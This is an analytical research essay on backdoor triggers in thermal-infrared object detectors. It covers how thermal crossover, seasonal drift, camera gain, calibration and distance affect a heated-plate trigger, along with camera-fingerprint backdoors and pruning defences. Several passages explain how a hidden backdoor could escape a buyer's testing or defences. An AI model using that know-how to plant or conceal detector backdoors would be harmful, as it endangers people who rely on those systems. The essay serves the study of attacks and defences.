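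Rain brings surfaces closer to the same temperature. It also coats metallic tape with water, and a film a tenth of a millimetre thick absorbs nearly all long-wave infrared and emits almost as strongly as paint, so wet tape should look much like wet paint. Dew and frost have a similar effect, and they tend to form on the clear nights when tape facing the sky would otherwise look very cold.

### When contrast vanishes and reverses

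A parked vehicle usually warms faster than the ground in the morning and cools faster in the evening, so their apparent temperatures cross about twice a day. At each crossing, called thermal crossover, the contrast between them vanishes and then reverses, so a car that was brighter than the road in the thermal image becomes darker.

Land and water show the same reversal on a larger scale. Water changes temperature slowly, so it tends to look cooler than sunlit land by day and warmer than land at night. Lee, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Caltech Aerial RGB-Thermal Dataset in the Wild*, trained a network to label every pixel of thermal images taken between 10 am and 5 pm, mostly from a drone. Its mean intersection over union across classes was 0.777 on other daytime images, 0.242 at sunrise and 0.193 at night. Its training images showed the same places by day, but it recognised water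 poorly once the contrast had reversed.

Reversal probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Lee and colleagues randomly split the daytime images between training and testing, and they sampled frames only 3 seconds apart when the camera was moving, so many daytime test images must have closely resembled training images. Changing the location also hurt performance about as much as changing the hour. When they trained the network on images from California, it scored 0.666 there, 0.193 in Kentucky and 0.084 in North Carolina.

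The most direct figures on how thermal crossover affects detectors come from drone detection. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) tested a YOLOv8 detector on long-wave infrared videos whose frames are labelled for crossover. The detector missed 37.7% of drones in frames without crossover and 65.3% in frames with it. The researchers caution that the effect of crossover cannot be fully separated from that of the drones and their surroundings. For example, the detector missed 11.9% of drones over water and 67.8% in urban scenes, and crossover may have been more common in some settings than in others.

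### Three markings at noon, dusk and night

A marking has its own crossovers with the paint around it, and their timing depends on what controls its temperature. The table compares three designs on a vehicle through a clear spring day and the cold night after it. The first is a plate at a constant 37°C, close to the upper setting of the heated signboard, the second is a plate that stays 10 degrees above the surrounding paint, and the third is a passive tape with an emissivity of 0.3 on paint with an emissivity of 0.9. The temperatures are illustrative, and the tape figures use the rule of thumb for reflective markings, which is 0.6 times the temperature difference between the surface and what it reflects.

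| | Noon | Dusk | Cold night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 20°C | 12°C | 2°C |
| Painted bodywork | 40°C | 12°C | −3°C |
| Asphalt behind the vehicle | 35°C | 18°C | 4°C |
| Plate at 37°C, compared with the paint | 3 degrees colder | 25 degrees warmer | 40 degrees warmer |
| Plate 10 degrees above the paint | 10 degrees warmer | 10 degrees warmer | 10 degrees warmer |
| Tape on the roof, reflecting sky at −15, −22 and −33°C | 33 degrees colder | 20 degrees colder | 18 degrees colder |
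| Tape on a door, reflecting walls and trees at 22, 14 and 3°C | 11 degrees colder | 1 degree warmer | 4 degrees warmer |

The plate at 37°C is a faint dark patch at noon and a very bright one at night. The paint passes through 37°C in the morning and again in the afternoon, and the plate disappears each time. A plate with only a heater would do worse, because a heater can't cool it. The sun would warm the plate to about the same temperature as the paint, and it would stay nearly invisible until the paint cooled below 37°C.

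In theory, keeping the plate a constant 10 degrees warmer than the paint avoids this, although the camera's gain still determines how many grey levels that difference spans. The plate's contrast with the asphalt also changes, from 15 degrees warmer than the road at noon to 4 at dusk and 3 at night, so a detector that had learned to compare the plate with the road would get a much weaker signal after dark.

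The roof tape's contrast keeps the same sign throughout and is strongest at noon because the bodywork is hottest then, but this is true only while the sky stays clear and the tape stays dry. The door tape's contrast reverses by dusk, when the thin metal has cooled to slightly below the temperature of the walls and trees the tape reflects, and the tape is almost invisible. In a mid-wave camera, the door tape might change at sunrise, before any surface had warmed, because daytime mid-wave images contain a substantial amount of reflected sunlight, as Lenhard and colleagues note. Tape that reflected the sun towards the camera could then look bright.

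A backdoor trained without counterexamples can tolerate some drift in grey level, so a plate whose temperature varied between 15 and 25 degrees above the paint's might still trigger it. Yin and colleagues published no evidence that a detector would respond to the same marking as a light patch in the morning and a dark patch in the afternoon unless its training included both.

### What months of thermal video show about detectors

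The best evidence on seasons is the Long-term Thermal Drift dataset, which Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues present in *Seasons in Drift*. It contains 298 hours of video from a long-wave camera overlooking the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark, recorded over eight months in two-minute clips every half hour and matched with weather records. The average temperature ranged from −0.5°C in February to 16.9°C in August, and average sunshine from 24 watts per square metre in January to 270 in July. In some seasons the grey levels of both the people and the background were inverted.

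One study trained two detectors to find people, using 100 images from February, and tested them on 100 images from each of three other months. It then repeated the experiment with 100 more training images from a week in March. The study scored the detectors by mean average precision.

| Detector | Training images | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | February | 79.3% | 48.6% | 48.3% |
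| YOLOv5 | February and March | 86.9% | 66.4% | 61.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | February | 64.0% | 25.6% | 31.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | February and March | 69.9% | 39.1% | 33.8% |

People are a useful comparison for a heated plate because their skin stays at a fairly steady temperature while the scene around them changes. The February detectors scored between two-fifths and three-fifths lower in April than in January. But clothes and the number of people in view also change with the season, so the drop can't be attributed to temperature alone.

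The images from March helped in every test, though they doubled the size of the training set. Nikolov and colleagues conclude that more varied training data made all their models more stable, but their detector results don't support this well. YOLOv5 scored 53.9% in April after training on images from a single day in February, and 48.6% after training on the same number of images from the whole month.

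They report that performance over time was most correlated with temperature, humidity, the day/night cycle and the amount of activity in the scene. The correlations were strongest for autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it. For the simpler of the two they tested, the correlation between temperature and the rebuilding error was 0.68. For the detectors, temperature's correlation with the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.26 for YOLOv5 and 0.35 for Faster R-CNN. Humidity's correlation with the F1-score was 0.26 for YOLOv5 and 0.46 for Faster R-CNN. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so temperature accounted for about 7% of the variation in YOLOv5's score and humidity for about 21% of the variation in Faster R-CNN's. Day or night made no statistically significant difference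 to YOLOv5.

Weak correlations are compatible with the large drops in the table, because a detector can do badly throughout August without doing worse on the hottest afternoons than on the mild ones. Air temperature alone would therefore probably not predict whether a trigger would work.

*ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition that used a larger set of labels from the same camera, covering people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles. Teams could train on the coldest day, week or month, and the organisers scored them on the other months with a stricter form of mean average precision. With a month of training data, the organisers' YOLOv5 model fell from 30.7% in January to 14.4% in July, and the winning entry fell from 41.4% to 25.7%. Accuracy declined as temperature rose and improved with humidity. Johansen and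 colleagues suggest that humidity helped because humid days tend to be cloudy and images are more uniform under full cloud.

The winning entry scored 47.8% in September, its best month, so accuracy did not simply decline with distance from the training month. The organisers deliberately chose cold training data. Training on July data and testing on January data would help show whether warm scenes are harder or just unfamiliar.

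More data has not removed the problem. *LTDv2* (Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor dataset with nine months of monitoring, more than a million frames and almost 7 million annotations. *Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection* (Zaben and Islam, 2026) adapted the training of a newer detector, YOLOv11, to thermal images, but the detector's mean average precision was still 61.0% in February and 43.8% in April. In a 2026 competition on the same data, 14 teams reached the final test, and the leading methods still had failures that depended on the month (Johansen, Parola and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge*).

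Some of this drift comes from the camera rather than the harbour. *Who Cares about the Weather?* (2023) explains that the Aalborg camera routinely recalibrated itself, so the same scene could look different in similar weather. The study also tested detectors trained to estimate the weather while detecting objects. Their accuracy did not clearly improve, and the weather signal they extracted was noisy. A similar difficulty would arise with a backdoor meant to respond to a plate at 37°C in any season, because the network would have to infer what 37°C looks like in each scene.

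### Vehicles by day, by night and at new ranges

The Aalborg videos show a harbour, mostly with people in it. For military vehicles, the main public source is a set of mid-wave infrared videos that the US Army recorded in a valley of dry scrubland. Each vehicle drove round a circle 100 metres across for a minute, by day and by night, at distances of 1 to 5 kilometres from the camera.

Detectors have generally found these vehicles more easily at night. In *YOLOatr*, a paper on a modified YOLOv5, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) report a mean average precision of 99.5% at night and 88.3% by day at 5 kilometres. An earlier detector scored 99.5% and 85.5% on the same comparison. Poster, Hu and Nasrabadi (2023), in *Long-Range Thermal Target Detection in Data-Limited Settings Using Restricted Receptive Fields*, attribute that detector's higher score at night to the greater contrast between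 vehicle and background. Darkness itself was probably not the main reason the Caltech network failed after dark, because that network had trained only on daytime images, while YOLOatr's training set included both day and night.

The same paper shows that a near-perfect score at one range may not carry over to another. Safdar and colleagues trained the detector on vehicles at 1 to 2.5 kilometres. It scored 99.6% on other frames from the same distances, which they call the correlated test, but 37.7% on vehicles at 3 kilometres, the decorrelated test. An ordinary YOLOv5 dropped from 99.4% to 26.3%. "Decorrelated" refers only to range here. Both tests mixed day and night, so neither measures how well a detector would work at a new hour or in a new season.

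Poster and colleagues found that the background accounted for part of such failures. They trained detectors at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kilometres and tested them at the distances in between. One version of YOLOv5 scored 77.2% at 3.5 kilometres but only 44.8% at 2.5, although the nearer vehicles were larger. The view at 3.5 kilometres was the same as at two of the training distances, but the view at 2.5 kilometres was new. When the researchers copied a detected vehicle to other parts of the same image, the detector missed most of the copies unless they included a 100-pixel-wide square of the original background.

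A backdoor could also depend on the trigger's background. The network might learn a warm plate against cool asphalt as a single pattern and fail to recognise the plate against asphalt that had been in the sun all day. Yin and colleagues' outdoor tests took place in a few familiar scenes, so they can't rule this out.

Poster and colleagues also point out that the Army set has no separate test images of the same vehicles under other conditions. The distributor, DSIAC, includes weather records with the images, so researchers could sort results by weather to some extent. But the set has only one short video for each vehicle, distance and time of day, so researchers can learn little from it about variation between days.

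### A silent trigger or an exposed one

None of these experiments used a trigger, and their percentages can't be converted into attack success rates. A plain plate is a simpler pattern than a person or a tank, so a detector might still recognise it in conditions where it no longer detects the vehicles. But an attacker's poisoned images may cover a much narrower range of conditions than the correctly labelled ones, in which case the backdoor would fail before ordinary detection did.

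Drift would affect the two main attacks differently. An attack that relabels a car as a person works only if the detector still finds the car, so anything that makes cars harder to find hinders it. The same conditions somewhat help an attack that hides the car, because near crossover the detector may miss the car with or without a plate. Counting those misses as successes would overstate the backdoor's effect. Yin and colleagues exclude them from their success rate, but at crossover that leaves fewer cars, probably the ones easiest to detect.

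Weather can also create the trigger by accident. Suppose a backdoor responds to a rectangle at least 10 degrees warmer than the paint around it, and a white van has a black panel in its door. In sunlight of 600 watts per square metre and a light wind, the panel is 28 degrees warmer than the paint, and the detector misses the van. At night, the panel and paint are the same temperature, and the detector finds the van. With Aalborg's sunlight averaged over day and night, the panel would be about 1 degree warmer than the paint in January and 13 degrees warmer in July. A buyer who tested the detector only in winter would probably miss the backdoor.

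If 20 of 1,000 test vehicles (2%) had such a panel, the backdoor could hide all 20 from the detector on a sunny summer afternoon and none on a winter night. An engineer who looked at the missed vehicles together might notice the panels. But the 2-point loss would be easy to overlook amid ordinary drift, since the YOLOv5 model in Aalborg lost 31 points between January and August without any tampering.

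Training the backdoor on a narrow range of temperatures would reduce these accidents, but the weather could then more easily silence the real plate.

### The test nobody has published

As of December 2026, no study appears to have tested the backdoor of a single poisoned detector, with its weights unchanged, on days and in seasons absent from its training. Such a study would film the same vehicles at several hours of the day, in sun, cloud and rain, with the active marking, with an inert marking of the same shape and with none. As a control, an untampered detector would need to process the same videos. Measuring the temperatures of the marking, the paint and the background would let researchers relate failures to contrast instead of the time of day. The videos without a marking would give the rate of accidental activation.

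The sample size would depend on the number of separate days, since thousands of frames from one afternoon share the same weather. If the trigger worked on all of 20 independent days, it could still fail on up to 14% of days overall, at the 95% confidence level.

A cheaper version could use the Aalborg recordings. Researchers could paste a digital block onto vehicles in the February images, train a detector on them, and then measure its response to lighter and darker blocks in every other month. This would test how well the learned rule holds when the season changes. It couldn't show what a real plate would look like in August, because the recordings are uncalibrated and their grey levels don't correspond to fixed temperatures.

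## How do camera gain, calibration and distance change the trigger?

In most thermal images used to train detectors, as in the Aalborg recordings, grey levels don't correspond to fixed temperatures. A plate held at 37°C beside the same paint can turn from light grey to dark grey when a hot exhaust comes into view or someone replaces the camera. A backdoored detector responds to the grey level it receives, so whether the plate triggers it depends as much on the processing between lens and network as on the plate's heater.

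### From radiation to a grey level

Most affordable thermal cameras use microbolometers, tiny resistors that warm up when infrared radiation falls on them. The warming changes their resistance, which the camera reads as a voltage. Saragadam, Dave and colleagues (2021), in *Thermal Image Processing via Physics-Inspired Deep Networks*, model the reading y of each pixel as

y = g·x + o + n

where x is the radiation from the scene, g the pixel's gain, o its offset and n random noise. Gain and offset differ from pixel to pixel and drift as the electronics warm the camera from inside, so a perfectly even wall comes out blotchy or striped. To correct this, many cameras regularly close a shutter, which gives every pixel the same even surface to look at, and adjust the pixels until they agree. The unevenness then slowly returns. With two small cameras, Saragadam and colleagues found that its pattern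 stayed nearly the same for about 20 frames but had changed considerably after 500.

A plate on a passing car may look slightly lighter or darker as it crosses the frame. In *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras*, Das, Matthies and Daftry (2020) observed this kind of variation for points that gave off constant radiation, and they consider low-cost uncooled cameras the most susceptible.

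Microbolometers also respond slowly. A pixel typically takes 10 milliseconds to register 63% of a change. If a plate 20 pixels wide crosses the image at 500 pixels a second, it covers each pixel long enough for the pixel to register 98% of the plate's contrast. At the same speed, a pixel registers only 63% of the contrast of a plate 5 pixels wide, and the plate leaves a faint trail.

After the correction, the camera holds a raw value of 14 or 16 bits for each pixel, which allows 16,384 or 65,536 levels. Converting that value into a temperature requires calibration. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Thermal Chameleon*, use the formula

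T = P / ln(R/(S − O) + F) − 273.15

where T is in degrees Celsius, S is the raw value, and the other letters are constants, some of them specific to the camera. The temperature in kelvin is proportional to P, so an error of 1.5% in P alone would shift a reading of 37°C by almost 5 degrees. That is nearly half the gap between the two temperatures at which Yin and colleagues ran their signboard. *Material-Segmented Per-Pixel Emissivity Correction for Thermographic Anomaly Detection in Cultural Heritage* (2026) reports that an error of 1.5% in the calibration constants cancelled the benefit of correcting for different building materials. It concludes that uncalibrated cameras support only relative claims, for example that one part of a wall is warmer than another.

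Detectors rarely receive either the raw values or the temperatures. The camera first squeezes each frame into 256 grey levels, and automatic gain control decides how. In the simplest version, which Das and colleagues also use in their model, the grey level is

p = 255 × (I − Iₘᵢₙ) / (Iₘₐₓ − Iₘᵢₙ)

where I is the pixel's signal, and Iₘᵢₙ and Iₘₐₓ are the weakest and strongest signals in that frame. A hot object entering the view raises Iₘₐₓ and darkens everything else, although the other objects radiate exactly as before. Treating the signal as proportional to temperature, take a scene that runs from 15 to 60°C and contains a plate at 50°C on paint at 40°C. The plate has a grey level of 198 and the paint 142. When an exhaust at 150°C appears, they drop to 66 and 47. The plate is still lighter than the paint, but the difference has shrunk from 57 levels to 19.

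Real cameras complicate this. Some processing ignores the hottest and coldest pixels, so a small exhaust has little effect. For example, ignoring the hottest 0.5% of a 640 × 512 image excludes about 1,600 pixels. The most common method in the drone datasets that Lenhard and colleagues reviewed is histogram equalisation, which gives more grey levels to the temperatures that fill more of the image. In its basic form, a plate's grey level depends on how much of the image is colder than the plate. The level is about 230 if 90% of the image is colder, but falls to 102 if the camera tilts down towards hot asphalt and only 40% is colder. Some surveillance cameras also sharpen the image and boost contrast locally, so more radiation doesn't always give a lighter grey, even within one frame.

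Lenhard and colleagues point out that datasets seldom include the settings needed to reverse this processing. Someone who poisons a published dataset therefore usually cannot tell what temperature a grey level represents.

### When a cold trigger looks hot

Yin and colleagues linked temperature to grey level by measuring points in several thermal images and fitting a curve:

p = 1.4221 × 10⁻⁴ T⁴ − 15.476

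The formula must be a fit in Celsius for one camera and a limited set of scenes, although its fourth power resembles the physical law for thermal radiation, which requires temperatures in kelvin. With T in kelvin, it gives a grey level of more than a million for the cooler setting of their signboard. With T in Celsius, it gives about 56 at 26.6°C and 245 at 36.8°C, which fall in the coldest-looking and hottest-looking of the four ranges they had tested digitally. The Celsius formula would make no sense as a physical law, because it gives surfaces at −30°C and 30°C the same grey level.

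The curve reaches 0 at 18.2°C and 255 at 37.1°C. It is much steeper at the hot end: values from 192 to 255 span little more than 2 degrees, while values from 0 to 63 span 9. If the curve held, a plate at 36.8°C would leave the hottest range after cooling by about 2 degrees, and one at 26.6°C would leave the coldest range after warming by less than 1 degree.

But the same curve can't hold in every image. Pixel values in nearly every image in their two public datasets run from 0 at the coldest point to 255 at the hottest, so every scene would have to run from about 18 to 37°C. Lee and colleagues report that the FLIR training images average 18.0°C with a standard deviation of 14.3 degrees, so around half of what those images show would be colder than the bottom of the curve.

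The next table shows the two signboard temperatures after a linear stretch in two invented scenes. Stretching radiation instead of temperature would change the figures by less than 15 levels.

| Coldest and hottest points in the scene | Plate at 26.6°C | Plate at 36.8°C | Temperature needed for a grey level of 192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15°C and 60°C | 66 | 124 | 49°C |
| −10°C and 30°C | 233 | 255 | 20°C |

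In the colder scene, the plate at 36.8°C is the hottest thing in view and appears white. A backdoor that responds only to levels between 192 and 255 would respond to the "cold" plate in the second scene but not to the "hot" plate in the first. To switch such a backdoor reliably, an attacker would have to know the temperatures of the plate and of the coldest and hottest things in view.

The published experiments don't test how camera gain, calibration or distance changes the trigger. The "temperature ranges" in the digital experiments were ranges of grey level, and the outdoor experiments took place in a few scenes on warm days.

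A backdoor without such a switch should be less sensitive to changes in gain. A linear stretch preserves the order of the grey levels, so a plate warmer than the paint stays lighter than the paint unless both are clipped to white. If the network has learned to respond to a plain rectangle lighter than its surroundings, a change in gain can weaken the trigger without reversing it.

### The same scene with different processing

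Two studies show how much the last step, converting raw values to 256 levels, affects ordinary detectors. In *Task-Driven Neural Adaptive Gain Control*, Javidnia (2025) trained detectors on FLIR images processed by the manufacturer's gain control, then froze their weights and tested them on the same scenes processed differently. A plain contrast stretch that ignored the most extreme 0.5% of values at each end lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision from 75.3% to 63.4% for people and from 77.2% to 66.2% for cars. A small network that learned to adjust the contrast to suit the detector raised it to 92.3% for people and 89.1% for cars.

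The plain stretch may have caused the fall by hiding useful detail, but the detector had also trained on images that looked different, which may have contributed. That mismatch matters for backdoors, because a trigger learned from one manufacturer's images would look different in another's. Average precision also dropped by more than 25 points when Javidnia saved the manufacturer's images as JPEGs at a quality setting of 50. A plain block should survive compression better than fine texture, but nobody appears to have tested this with a thermal trigger.

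Lee and colleagues separated the two causes by training a new detector for each type of processing. Their "raw" images used one fixed scale, so a given raw value always had the same brightness. The other type stretched each image between its own minimum and maximum. On the FLIR images, the YOLOX detector had a mean average precision of 37.9% with the fixed scale and 50.8% with the stretch, and Sparse R-CNN had 12.3% and 37.9%. RetinaNet scored about the same with both (20.1% and 22.3%). On images from a Korean valley, which the detectors had not trained on, RetinaNet did better with the fixed scale (27.7% against 20.8%), while YOLOX still did better with the stretch.

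Engineers usually have a good reason to rescale each image, even though this discards the absolute temperature. But Lee and colleagues got their best results on the FLIR images by converting the raw values to degrees Celsius and using a network to determine how those temperatures map to brightness. A detector that receives calibrated temperatures could in principle recognise a plate at 37°C in any scene. That would make a temperature-controlled trigger more dependable, although reflections would still affect the temperature the camera measured.

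### A different camera

Lenhard and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the camera. They used recordings of the same drone flights by two long-wave cameras, a FLIR and an InfraTec, and trained a separate YOLOv8 detector on each camera's recordings. The scores are mean average precision at a lenient overlap threshold of 0.25.

| Training camera | Tested on FLIR | Tested on InfraTec |
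|---|---|---|
| FLIR | 0.625 | 0.459 |
| InfraTec | 0.614 | 0.690 |

Changing cameras barely lowered the score in one direction but cut it by a third in the other. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the cameras also differed in viewpoint, field of view and resolution. The InfraTec images are 1,024 pixels wide and the FLIR images 640, so some of the gap could come from the size and sharpness of the drones rather than their grey levels.

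In one FLIR sequence, the contrast of the whole image changed abruptly, as it would after a gain adjustment, and the detector lost a drone it had been detecting, even though the drone was still visible in the following frames. This single example gives no failure rate, but it shows that gain can matter from one moment to the next. A passing hot engine might similarly change the gain and stop a plate from triggering a backdoor for a few frames.

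Colour maps can cause a larger mismatch. One of the datasets shows temperature in false colours, and detectors trained on grey images scored below 0.1 on it. A detector trained on the false-colour images scored 0.764 on the FLIR images, higher than the detector trained on FLIR images. A trigger learned as a light grey rectangle might therefore fail when the user switches to a colour display, though one learned in colour might still work on grey images.

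*Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (Liiv, Soodla and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences in how drones look across several public datasets and attributes them to the sensors and their gain control. The datasets also contain different drones and backgrounds, so the cameras may not explain all of the differences. The paper also found that, for YOLOv13 and the transformer-based RF-DETR, training on 20,000 synthetic images worked no better than training on 100 real ones. The synthetic drones were too uniform. The strength of the brightness edges varied over four times as much in crops of real drones.

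A trigger pasted into an image has the same fault, because a digital block of a single grey level has no sensor noise, uneven heating or blurred edges. A network could learn their absence as part of the trigger and respond less to a real plate. Unless their training data included images of the real board, the high success rates that Yin and colleagues achieved outdoors suggest that this was not a serious problem for them.

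If a detector loses a third of its score on a new camera, its buyer will probably retrain it or choose training images that match the camera to restore ordinary detection. Those images would also suit the trigger.

### How far away the plate still counts

The trigger covers fewer pixels as it gets farther from the camera. Zhu and colleagues report that the camera behind an earlier release of the FLIR dataset has a 45° horizontal field of view across 640 pixels. These figures can be used to estimate how many pixels wide a 30-centimetre plate and a 1.8-metre-wide car would appear at a given distance.

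| Distance | Plate | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 23 pixels | 139 pixels |
| 25 m | 9 pixels | 56 pixels |
| 50 m | 5 pixels | 28 pixels |
| 100 m | 2 pixels | 14 pixels |

As the car gets farther away, the plate keeps the same size relative to it, as the digital blocks did in training, but the network has fewer pixels to distinguish the plate from a window or a badge. The finest grid in YOLOv8 has cells 8 pixels wide, and beyond about 29 metres the plate is narrower than one cell. Lenhard and colleagues' detector missed 70.5% of drones with boxes smaller than 8 × 8 pixels in area, compared with 34.3% of those between 16 × 16 and 32 × 32. These rates don't apply directly to a plate, which is a detail on a larger object, but the plate also loses detail as it gets smaller in the image.

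Image size can also overstate how much detail a camera captured. The HTI-301 camera that Yin and colleagues used saves images 1,420 pixels wide from a sensor 384 pixels wide, so a plate 20 pixels wide in the image spans only about five sensor pixels.

When the plate no longer fills a pixel, its apparent brightness changes too. *Noncontact Body Temperature Measurement* explains that an infrared thermometer aimed at too small a target averages the target with its surroundings. A camera pixel does the same. If a plate 20 degrees warmer than the paint fills a quarter of a pixel, that pixel looks only about 5 degrees warmer.

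Viewing angle also matters mainly because it changes the trigger's apparent size. Das and colleagues cite measurements showing that the emissivity of nearly all practical surfaces stays almost constant up to 45° from straight on. At 60°, a plate's emissivity might be a few per cent lower, but the plate looks half as wide.

### What the air takes away

Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb some of the infrared radiation on its way to the camera. Das and Singh, in *Performance Modelling of Electro-optical Devices for Military Target Acquisition*, model the loss for thermal imagers. The apparent temperature difference at a distance R is

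ΔT × e^(−kR)

where ΔT is the difference close up and k describes the air. For clear conditions they use a k of 1.071 per kilometre, which seems high for the long-wave band. With that value, a 10-degree difference shrinks to 9 degrees at 100 metres, 3.4 at 1 kilometre and 0.4 at 3 kilometres. Automatic gain control can stretch a weak difference again, but it stretches the noise with it.

The model then estimates how many pairs of light and dark stripes an observer could make out across the target, a common measure of how much detail an imager shows. For the sharper of the two imagers described, a 30-centimetre plate 10 degrees warmer than the hull would span about 1.8 pairs at 1.5 kilometres and 0.6 at 3 kilometres. Making the plate 20 degrees warmer raises the 3-kilometre figure only to about 0.7, because detail grows with the logarithm of the temperature difference. Doubling the plate's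 width doubles the figure, so size helps much more than heat over long distances.

Das and Singh calculate that an average thermal imager can recognise a tank at about 3,500 metres in clear weather and 2,000 metres in poor weather. A marking on the tank is much smaller, so as distance increases, an observer would lose sight of it well before the tank. A neural network can't recover detail that the camera never recorded either, though it may use the pixels differently from a human observer.

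### Does measured temperature stay the same with distance?

Yin and colleagues state that it does, because the camera corrects for distance. They cite Zhu and colleagues, who used the same camera model and report the same result but don't give the measurements. They conclude that the grey level doesn't change either.

Laboratory tests of other cameras show that this does not hold in general. In *Factors Influencing Temperature Measurements from Miniaturized Thermal Infrared (TIR) Cameras*, readings of a blackbody, a nearly ideal radiator kept at a known temperature, fell by about 6°C in one test as the distance grew from 0.5 to 4 metres. Readings from another camera, the FLIR E8-XT, changed by 5 to 10°C. The one exception was the WIRIS camera, whose reading of a 35°C source did not decline up to 2 metres but dropped by more than 3°C at 4 metres. *Thermography for disease detection in livestock*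 cites a smaller fall of up to 2°C between 0.5 and 3 metres. It also describes an experiment in which the error grew steadily with distance even though the researchers had entered the correct settings.

*Application of Infrared Thermography in the Detection of Hoof Disease and Lameness* attributes such falls to gases in the air, but over a few metres that can't be the main reason. Even with Das and Singh's high value for k, 3.5 metres of air would remove only 0.4% of the contrast, or 0.04 degrees of a 10-degree difference. Blurring is a likelier cause, because the signal from a source that covers fewer pixels mixes more with that of its cooler surroundings. Some cameras correct for distance, humidity and their own temperature, according to *Wound Bed Temperature has Potential to Indicate Infection Status*, but correcting for air can't separate plate from paint when both fall within one pixel.

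In building inspection, distance seems to matter less. *A Review of Infrared Thermography for Delamination Detection on Infrastructures and Buildings* concludes that distances up to 10 metres have little effect on whether inspectors can find hidden defects. This is compatible with the laboratory results, because an inspector needs only to see that one patch is warmer than the next. Distance should likewise matter less for a backdoor that responds to any light rectangle than for one that responds to a narrow range of grey levels, because on Yin and colleagues' curve, a drop in the reading from 36.8 to 30.8°C lowers the grey level from 245 to about 113.

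A plate's grey level can change with distance even if the camera measures temperature perfectly. Moving the camera back brings more sky, road or buildings into view, and the gain adjusts to them. The grey level is most likely to stay constant over short distances, when the plate covers many pixels and the scene's coldest and hottest points stay the same.

### The camera itself as the trigger

Differences between cameras can also be the trigger. In *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2023) built image classifiers that gave the attacker's chosen label to any photograph taken with one smartphone and classified photographs from nine others normally. The attack required no marks on objects and no changes to pixels. The classifiers responded to the phone's "fingerprint", the faint traces that its sensor defects and image processing leave in every picture.

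One study used photographs of ten kinds of object taken with ten phone models, with 200 pictures for each combination. The attack succeeded on 90.7% to 99.8% of pictures from the phone chosen as the trigger, depending on the type of network. It also succeeded on at least 94.9% of that phone's pictures of other objects, which suggests that the networks had not simply memorised the scenes. Accuracy on the other phones' pictures stayed within about 1.4 percentage points of an untampered network's.

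Changing the labels was not enough to plant this backdoor in a standard network. Guo and colleagues first trained a network to identify cameras, used part of it to build a specially designed backdoored network, and then trained a standard network to imitate that one. The attacker must therefore control the training. Because every phone was a different model, the experiment can't show whether the backdoor would respond to one particular phone or to every phone of that model.

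Part of the fingerprint comes from the way phones fill in missing colours, which a thermal camera with a single grey channel doesn't do. Thermal cameras leave other traces, such as uneven pixel response, gain curves, compression and text printed over the image. The pattern of uneven pixels drifts and changes whenever the shutter closes, so it would probably make a poor long-term fingerprint. Gain curves and printed text are more stable. In Lenhard and colleagues' tests, a detector sometimes reported drones where there was only printed text, which suggests that networks pick up such traces without anyone intending it.

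As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a camera-fingerprint backdoor for a thermal detector. If one worked, a buyer who tested the detector with a different camera would see nothing wrong. But the attacker could not target a particular vehicle, because the backdoor would affect every scene the camera recorded.

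## Could such a backdoor be found, removed or blocked by a second camera?

Testing a detector on clean images is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. A buyer who has only the finished model can try to repair it or search it for a trigger, and one who also has the training images can check them for signs of tampering. A colour camera beside the thermal one gives a second view of every scene. Yin and colleagues tested three defences that work on the finished model, using their own thermal detectors, and none of them worked well.

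### Pruning and retraining

Pruning removes neurons from a trained network. As a defence, it relies on some neurons being inactive on clean images and responding mainly to the trigger, like the trigger filters that Gu and colleagues found in their digit-reading network. Deleting the neurons that are least active on clean images should then remove the backdoor before accuracy drops much. Fine-pruning also retrains the network briefly on clean images to restore accuracy and weaken any remaining backdoor.

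Yin and colleagues tried pruning and retraining on a YOLOv5 model with a backdoor that stopped it detecting cars carrying a block with a grey level between 192 and 255. Before any repair, the attack succeeded 95.41% of the time, and clean average precision was 78.3% for people and 81.7% for cars. They pruned the last four, six or eight layers, removing 50%, 80% or 95% of the neurons in them, and then retrained each pruned model for 20 rounds. The table shows four of the nine combinations, with results in per cent.

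| Layers pruned | Neurons removed | Pruned: people | Pruned: cars | Pruned: attack success | Retrained: people | Retrained: cars | Retrained: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 | 50 | 77.3 | 80.9 | 95.41 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 9.24 |
| Last 6 | 95 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 95.42 | 22.7 | 33.9 | 13.28 |
| Last 8 | 50 | 26.2 | 42.7 | 63.33 | 23.7 | 34.8 | 65.44 |
| Last 8 | 95 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 24.9 | 29.4 | 14.14 |

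Removing 95% of the neurons in the last six layers lowered accuracy by about 4 points for people and 7 for cars but left the backdoor intact, so the backdoor evidently didn't depend on idle neurons in those layers. Pruning two more layers weakened the backdoor but ruined the detector. In the standard YOLOv5, the earliest of those eight layers feeds the finest detection grid directly and the other two grids through later layers, so damage there affects every prediction. The 0% success rate in the last row means little, because this model found hardly any cars even without the trigger.

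The fine-pruning results are stranger. In the first row, pruning left the detector almost as accurate as before, but retraining on clean images, which should have raised accuracy, cut it to 19.3% for people and 25.2% for cars. In all nine combinations, the retrained models ended up between 19% and 27% for people and between 25% and 38% for cars, whether the pruned model had been nearly intact or nearly useless. The retraining must have caused most of the loss in accuracy, perhaps because the learning rate was too high or there were too few clean images, but Yin and colleagues report neither figure.

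A detector that has lost most of its ability to detect cars may well have lost its response to the trigger too, so the fall to 9.24% doesn't show that fine-pruning can remove a thermal backdoor. It also doesn't show that well-tuned retraining would fail.

### Retraining on deliberately difficult images

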